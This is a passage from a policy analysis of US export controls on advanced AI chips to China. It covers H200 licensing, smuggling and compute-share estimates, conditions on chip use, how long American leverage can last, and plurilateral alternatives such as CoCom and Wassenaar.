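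The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026, and the records mark them "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). In July, BIS official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a very small quantity of chips had reached China (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026).

Beijing was the main obstacle. In January it told companies that it would allow H200 imports only in special cases, such as university research. In July it relented somewhat and let leading AI companies apply if they stated how many chips they wanted and why. The total might stay under 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) said Beijing wanted to ease a temporary shortage of training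 chips without giving up on self-sufficiency.

By mid-August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s. Regulators wanted the companies to keep most of their licensed chips in Hong Kong, which lacks the power to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

Sales then picked up, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October. At $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips, or 9 per cent of the number BIS had approved for Nvidia and AMD together. Their combined computing power is about an eighth of Epoch AI's median estimate of the amount smuggled into China through 2025. In November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without giving a reason that the company had stopped these shipments and had no current plans for more,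 according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

### Does trading controls away undermine them?

Two facts suggest that the American controls hurt China. It suspended its broadest mineral controls in a bargain that included an American concession on the Affiliates Rule, and companies asked to send it millions of restricted chips. In April 2026, the chairmen of the House intelligence and foreign affairs committees, Rick Crawford and Brian Mast, said after a classified briefing that the controls had strengthened America's lead in AI. Their statement, the House Intelligence Committee's *Chairmen Crawford, Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China* (2026), also called for tighter controls, so it wasn't a neutral assessment.

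The truce is weaker evidence than it looks, because each side mostly gave up measures it had only just introduced, which largely returned both to where they had been in early September 2025. The United States kept the Entity List and most of its chip controls, and China kept its rare-earth licences from April. Beijing's handling of the H20 and H200 shows that it valued the chips less than its AI companies did, since it was willing to leave those companies short of computing power to protect the market for Chinese chips.

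The United States justifies its controls by the military uses of AI, but the 25 per cent payment on H200 sales doesn't make the chips less useful to an army. In January, Mast warned that China would probably overtake the United States in AI if Nvidia could sell its chips there freely, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). Kessler nevertheless pressed BIS staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Tencent and Alibaba, two of the approved buyers, are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, though the Pentagon added some buyers only after BIS had approved their licences.

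The administration can answer that a chip becomes less sensitive as better ones appear, and that BIS still bars military users and the newer Blackwell chips. That is a reasonable case for a higher performance limit, but it doesn't explain why BIS would consider an H200 that has passed through an American port and refuse by default the same chip shipped directly from Taiwan. Testing in the United States explains part of the difference, but Washington could have approved a laboratory in Taiwan, so the tariff is a more convincing explanation.

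This probably matters less in American courts, which seldom question the government's security judgements, than in Congress and among allied governments. A week after the H200 rule took effect, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill that would let Congress block AI chip exports, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026). The Dutch government has objected to the MATCH Act mainly on grounds of sovereignty, so there is little direct evidence that the H200 sales have cost Washington allied support. But the sales make Washington's request harder to defend, because it would be asking ASML to give up business in China for security after collecting a share of Nvidia's sales there.

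The two kinds of concession also differ in how easily Washington can take them back. The Affiliates Rule will return in January 2027 unless BIS extends the suspension, although subsidiaries of listed companies will have had more than a year to stock up. BIS can refuse new H200 licences, but chips already delivered to China could keep running for years.

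## How long can the leverage last, and what can it govern?

American export rules work abroad because nearly every advanced AI chip depends on a few companies that need American technology. Political scientists have studied this kind of power in banking and on the internet, and their work suggests how it might weaken over time.

### Power from a central position

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) argues that global networks can concentrate economic power, contrary to the common view that globalisation spreads it. Many networks grow unevenly because a newcomer usually gains most by joining the one that most others already use. Banks, for example, want the messaging system that other banks use. Chip designers want the foundry with the best manufacturing process, and their orders pay for the foundry's next process.

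A state can exploit such a hub by watching what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or by shutting an opponent out, which they call the chokepoint effect. One of their examples is SWIFT, the Belgian network that carries payment instructions between banks. After the September 11 attacks, the US Treasury used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under Western pressure.

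The state needs effective jurisdiction over the hub, and domestic institutions that can use it. Jurisdiction is hard to get by ordinary means. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) link Swiss-headquartered companies to nine positions in the AI supply chain, only one of which is in Switzerland. Vietnam hosts four positions, but its own companies hold one. They conclude that neither hosting a position nor being home to the company that holds it is enough to give a government control. The United States gets round the problem by attaching its jurisdiction to the product.

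The leverage is stronger than the institutions that apply it. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and that BIS then delayed Megaspeed's listing for months. If the reports are right, the largest company BIS regulates can slow its enforcement, even though BIS can stop TSMC with a letter.

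Using a hub against one customer also gives the others a reason to build alternatives. Suppose a cut-off would cost a company $1 billion, and seeing another customer cut off raises its estimate of the risk from zero to 5 per cent a year. It should then be willing to pay up to $50 million a year for an alternative, even one that is worse and that it never needs.

The United States and China also depend on each other. *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that, in addition to the rare earths, more than 5 per cent of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy comes from China. But Epoch AI traced chips through the two economies' input-output tables and estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to a semiconductor supply shock as the United States.

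### How much of the world's compute is at stake?

Plants in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, so researchers can track the chips through customs records. From these records, Epoch AI estimates that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including chips China made itself. A Taiwanese news report on the data, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), puts the American share of new compute in the first half of 2026 at 78 per cent. It also puts China's share at 18 per cent by number of chips, which is higher than its share of compute because many of its chips are weaker models.

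Epoch AI's estimate, based on sales, is quite different. In April 2026 it calculated that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Sellers had delivered about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by then, so 5 per cent is about 1 million. Adding Epoch's range for smuggling, 290,000 to 1.6 million, raises the Chinese share to between 6 and 13 per cent, which is consistent with the customs figure. Counts of known data centres are less reliable for China. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own figures for Chinese clusters as lower bounds because they include only verified systems.

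The customs estimate puts only 28 per cent of the compute outside the United States. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71 per cent of the world total at the end of 2025, counting their servers in every country. Washington can regulate those companies directly, so extraterritorial rules matter most for foreign operators and for Chinese companies at home and abroad.

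### Denying chips

Denial requires less from other governments than any other use of these rules. BIS refuses a licence, and a few manufacturers that need American tools or customers decline to ship.

Resellers are the weak point. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so that would be equivalent to roughly a million H100s, in the upper half of Epoch's range.

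Denial can still work despite leaks of this size, because its purpose is to keep the total down, but it is much less certain to prevent one big project. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or under 1.4 million each on average. Adding Epoch's median estimate for smuggling to its sales-based count gives China about 1.7 million in all. Beijing could in principle have given one developer as much compute as a leading American one by taking most of what everybody else in China had. Export controls wouldn't have stopped this, though it would have been slow and expensive because the chips are scattered among many owners and sites.

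### Setting conditions on use

A licence can also limit how the buyer uses the chips. The operator then has to investigate its customers, and the host government has to let someone check that those limits are followed.

In early 2026 BIS drafted a worldwide system of this kind. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) describes the draft based on press leaks. Purchases of fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have qualified for a light procedure. Larger purchases would have needed advance approval, and the buyers would probably have had to disclose their tenants and accept inspections. If more than 200,000 chips were going to one company, the host government would have had to give security assurances and the company would have had to invest in American AI.

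The administration withdrew the draft on 13 March, eight days after Bloomberg reported it. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, agreed that the draft could limit the spread of the technology, but said its global scope suggested Washington wanted leverage over allies. Fudan University objects that the draft would have turned data centres on foreign soil into something like American enclaves. The Dutch complaint about the MATCH Act is similar, so the objection does not come only from China, where it might be expected.

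Some buyers accept conditions. The United Arab Emirates agreed to remove Huawei equipment, among other terms, and in November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 Blackwell chips for two companies, one there and one in Saudi Arabia. With China, conditions failed for months because the two governments' demands were incompatible. American licences required Chinese buyers to use their H200s inside China, while Beijing had told companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their operations abroad, as Tom's Hardware reported.

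Conditions on customers also don't control which models run on the chips. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that Chinese models can spread on American-built infrastructure. If a Thai company downloads a Chinese model with published weights and runs it on rented Nvidia chips for Thai users, the November 2026 limit on remote access doesn't apply, because no Chinese company is renting the chips.

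### Learning where the chips are

BIS already requires some sellers to report their sales, and Congress has considered requiring chips to have location verification. Customs records give national totals, but they can't show who is using a chip. ChinaTalk argues that the US government can't know how China uses its compute unless cloud providers identify their customers.

Sellers can supply most of the first record of a sale. After that, BIS depends on the owner, whose government may object. Fudan University notes that if BIS made location checks a condition of buying even small numbers of chips, the United States could end up monitoring a European research institute's servers.

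The information is worst for the chips that matter most. Smuggled chips have false records, and a Huawei chip that goes from a Shanghai plant to a data centre in Inner Mongolia appears in no exporter's files. Researchers can sometimes find the data centre instead, although satellite images don't show what its chips are computing. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment and company disclosures to estimate that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s.

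### Supporting an international agreement

If the United States and China wanted to cap the size of training runs, export rules would give negotiators a common measure of chip performance and partial sales records for starting an inventory. The rules would also let Washington offer China more chips as a concession.

Some supporters of strict controls argue that the United States can risk slowing its own AI development only if China slows down too, according to Rhodium Group, which associates the argument with Anthropic and others. Controls would slow China without its consent, whereas an agreement would need that consent and would also have to reassure Beijing about American data centres. Export law would help little with that reassurance, because it does not govern how an operator in Virginia uses its chips. Washington would need domestic legislation and would have to let somebody inspect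 the results.

An agreement also needs much better information than denial does. Training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 100,000 H100s could do that in about five months. The 660,000 chips in Epoch's median smuggling estimate would be enough for six such clusters. A leak of 3 per cent of world supply is tolerable for a policy of keeping China behind, but it could make a cap on training runs impossible to verify.

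It is also unclear what Washington still has to offer, since it has already eased its controls in exchange for rare earths and a share of Nvidia's revenue. Beijing would have to believe that any further easing would last, and the record since 2025 gives it little reason to.

### What happens when supply stops

Denying a country new chips works gradually, because the country keeps the chips it already has while everyone else buys more. How quickly it works depends on how fast the world's total AI computing power grows. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the computing power of new AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, the installed total will eventually grow at the same rate.

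Take a country with 2 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly China's position. If it gets no more chips and none of them wear out, its share after *t* years is:

share = 10% ÷ 2.5^*t*

The share halves about every nine months. The table compares this with two cases in which the country gets more chips. In one, domestic factories make 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, slightly more than Epoch expects Huawei to make, and then double their output each year. In the other, 3 per cent of the world's new chips leak into the country, about the rate Epoch's median estimate implies. The world total is the same in every case.

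| End of year | World total | No new supply | Domestic production | Diversion | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20 million | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2026 | 50 million | 4.0% | 6.0% | 5.8% | 7.8% |
| 2027 | 125 million | 1.6% | 4.0% | 4.1% | 6.5% |
| 2028 | 312.5 million | 0.6% | 2.9% | 3.4% | 5.7% |

In the long run, a country's share of the stock approaches its share of new supply. A country that smuggles in a steady 3 per cent of new supply therefore stays at about 3 per cent of the stock indefinitely, though smugglers would have to move 5.6 million H100-equivalents in 2028, up from 0.9 million in 2026. A country that relies on domestic production that only doubles each year keeps losing share, because total supply grows faster. The Council on Foreign Relations finds a similar decline for Huawei, even on deliberately generous assumptions. It estimates that Huawei's output of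 computing power falls from 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2 per cent in 2027.

The result depends heavily on how fast the world total grows. If it grew by only 50 per cent a year, the cut-off country would still have 3 per cent of it after three years, instead of 0.6 per cent. A slump in AI investment would therefore weaken the American controls even if the rules stayed the same.

Old chips also keep doing the work they did before. The country's 2 million H100-equivalents are 20 times as many as it would take to repeat Grok 4's training in five months. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a leading run would need the country's whole stock after 1.9 years, around the middle of 2027. Until then, the country could keep up in training by moving chips from other uses.

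It would fall behind faster at running models. Newer chips have improved more in memory and connections than in raw speed. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold.

### Have the controls slowed Chinese AI?

Chinese models are behind, but estimates of the gap vary. Brookings, a Washington think tank, puts it at several months or more. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts it at up to nine months, and mentions both export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the output of a better one.

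Nine months is a shorter lag than one would expect from compute alone. If leading training runs grow fivefold a year, a developer with a seventh of its rival's compute reaches a run of any given size about 14 months later (log 7 ÷ log 5 = 1.2 years). The comparison is crude, because national totals are a poor guide to what any one developer has. But it suggests Chinese developers make up part of the difference in other ways, such as distillation, published research and more efficient training.

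RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) offers another explanation: controls affect a whole ecosystem more than a single training run. A company short of chips can put most of them into one good model, but it then has fewer for experiments and for serving customers. RAND concludes that the controls have slowed China substantially, despite long delays in closing loopholes. ITIF (2024), a technology policy think tank, judged that the controls had achieved little and had helped China develop its own suppliers.

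It is hard to tell how much export controls explain why Chinese companies have fewer AI chips than American ones, mainly because Chinese companies also have less money to spend. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, according to Brookings, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, by Epoch AI's estimate. Without export controls, Chinese companies would still have bought far fewer chips than American ones. But a company that can't get chips has less to sell, so the controls may have caused some of the revenue gap.

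The cost of compute gives more direct evidence. Epoch estimates that Huawei's Inner Mongolian site cost $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 per H100-equivalent, and that a site Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana cost $35 billion for 700,000 H100-equivalents, or $50,000 each. Amazon uses its own chips there, but on these estimates a Chinese developer seems to pay over 50% more for the same computing power. That supports the claim that the controls have made compute scarcer and more expensive in China, though it doesn't support any particular number of months.

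The Huawei site has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch expects the Huawei site to grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. But the capacity of the world's largest site has been doubling every seven months. If that continues, the Huawei site will have less than 3 per cent of the largest site's capacity by then.

### What would shorten or extend the leverage?

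Washington can shorten its leverage fastest by approving chip sales to China. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours controls, estimated that the United States would obtain 31 times as much new AI compute as China in 2026 if it banned chip exports to China and none were smuggled. If it approved exports of the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip, the ratio would fall below four. Actual imports won't match the first scenario, but the comparison shows how much a single licensing decision could narrow the gap.

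Rhodium Group modelled the ratio of compute installed in the United States to all compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad. In its transactional scenario, Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud companies. In its strict scenario, the US government enforces its restrictions on renting and smuggling and stops licensing H200s.

| Scenario | Ratio in 2027 | 2030, if China's chip output grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
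|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Strict enforcement makes a large difference in 2030 if Chinese chipmaking disappoints, and a much smaller one if it succeeds. Opponents of the controls, including Nvidia's Jensen Huang, say that strict rules push China to advance its chipmaking faster. If they are right, the realistic choice is between 5 with looser rules and 5 with strict ones. Rhodium expects a mixed outcome between the two scenarios.

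Chinese chips can reduce the leverage without matching Nvidia's, as long as they are good enough for what the buyer wants. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that they already run popular models and are beginning to train some. Morgan Stanley expects Chinese suppliers to have 86 per cent of their home market in 2030, according to Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China’s AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout*. *Escape Velocity*, by the industry analyst firm Futurum, says China is one cycle behind in high-bandwidth memory rather than a decade, and that the Chinese company CXMT is shipping in 2026 the equivalent of memory that SK Hynix shipped in volume in 2024. The claim about CXMT looks premature, given the reports that no Chinese company was making such memory in volume in late November.

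More efficient training weakens any rule based on a fixed amount of compute. A customer just under BIS's limit for rented chips would need about 386 days to complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations. If developers halved the computation needed for a given result every year, the same customer could get the same result in about 97 days two years later. BIS could lower the limit, but the lower limit would cover many more ordinary customers.

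Washington has other advantages. Each new chip generation makes the installed stock less competitive, and China's chipmakers need foreign lithography machines, which need foreign maintenance. Software also ties developers to Nvidia. Epoch AI calls the Chinese alternatives buggy, unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training, when they can get them, for at least the next few years. A strict export policy weakens this software advantage by pushing Chinese engineers onto Huawei's tools, but it does not weaken the lithography advantage.

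### One country's rules or a group's?

A plurilateral regime is an arrangement among a limited group of countries. The United States and its Cold War allies had one called CoCom from about 1950 to 1994. It kept common lists of goods to withhold from the Soviet bloc and let members object to each other's exceptions. Violations still occurred at times. In the 1980s, for example, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine illegally sold the Soviet Union machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers.

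Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has 42 members, none of which can veto another's individual sales. It changes its control lists by consensus, and Russia is a member, so it is a poor place to agree on controls against Russia's partners. Taiwan, Malaysia and Singapore don't belong to it. A regime for compute would therefore need a new, smaller group that includes at least the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands.

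| | American rules alone | A plurilateral regime |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Can take effect the day BIS issues them | Months or years |
| Reach | Foreign goods with an American connection, but often without local enforcement | Everything leaving a member's territory, with its own customs officers and courts, but nothing from non-members |
| Staying power | Depends on American technology and on who is in office | Survives the loss of American parts, but members can weaken it or leave |

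Delay weakens export controls when buyers can stockpile. Japan's controls on chipmaking tools took effect nine months after the American ones, and the Dutch controls nearly eleven months after. At recent growth rates, the world's stock of AI compute more than doubles in eleven months. Chipmaking machines run for decades, and a later agreement cannot recover those delivered before the controls took effect, though suppliers can still refuse to maintain them.

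American rules have changed quickly in both directions. Since January 2025 Washington has issued a worldwide licensing scheme, abandoned it, drafted another and withdrawn that too. Three days after the second withdrawal, the Commerce Department invited companies to propose packages of American chips, models and software for export. A foreign government planning a data centre for the 2030s can't tell which of these policies it will face. It would probably get more certainty from a treaty-like arrangement, since each member would have to persuade the others before changing the rules.

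The United States would still dominate such a group. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) puts spending on compute by the largest American technology companies at about $670 billion this year, out of almost $1 trillion worldwide. Allies could also combine against Washington. The political scientist Victor Cha proposes "collective resilience", in which countries respond together to economic coercion against any one of them (USC Center on Public Diplomacy). Cha had China in mind, but Europe's support for the Dutch over the MATCH Act follows the same logic.

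A regime for chipmaking machines would need only a small group of suppliers, most of which already have similar controls. A regime for rented compute would be harder to set up because it would also need the countries where the data centres are. CNAS (2025) recommends drawing these countries closer through technology partnerships and giving them access to useful AI applications, so that they have less need for leading-edge chips of their own. Malaysia or Brazil would probably also want a guaranteed supply of chips in return for checking who rents them, and the United States would then have to give up some of its freedom to refuse exports.
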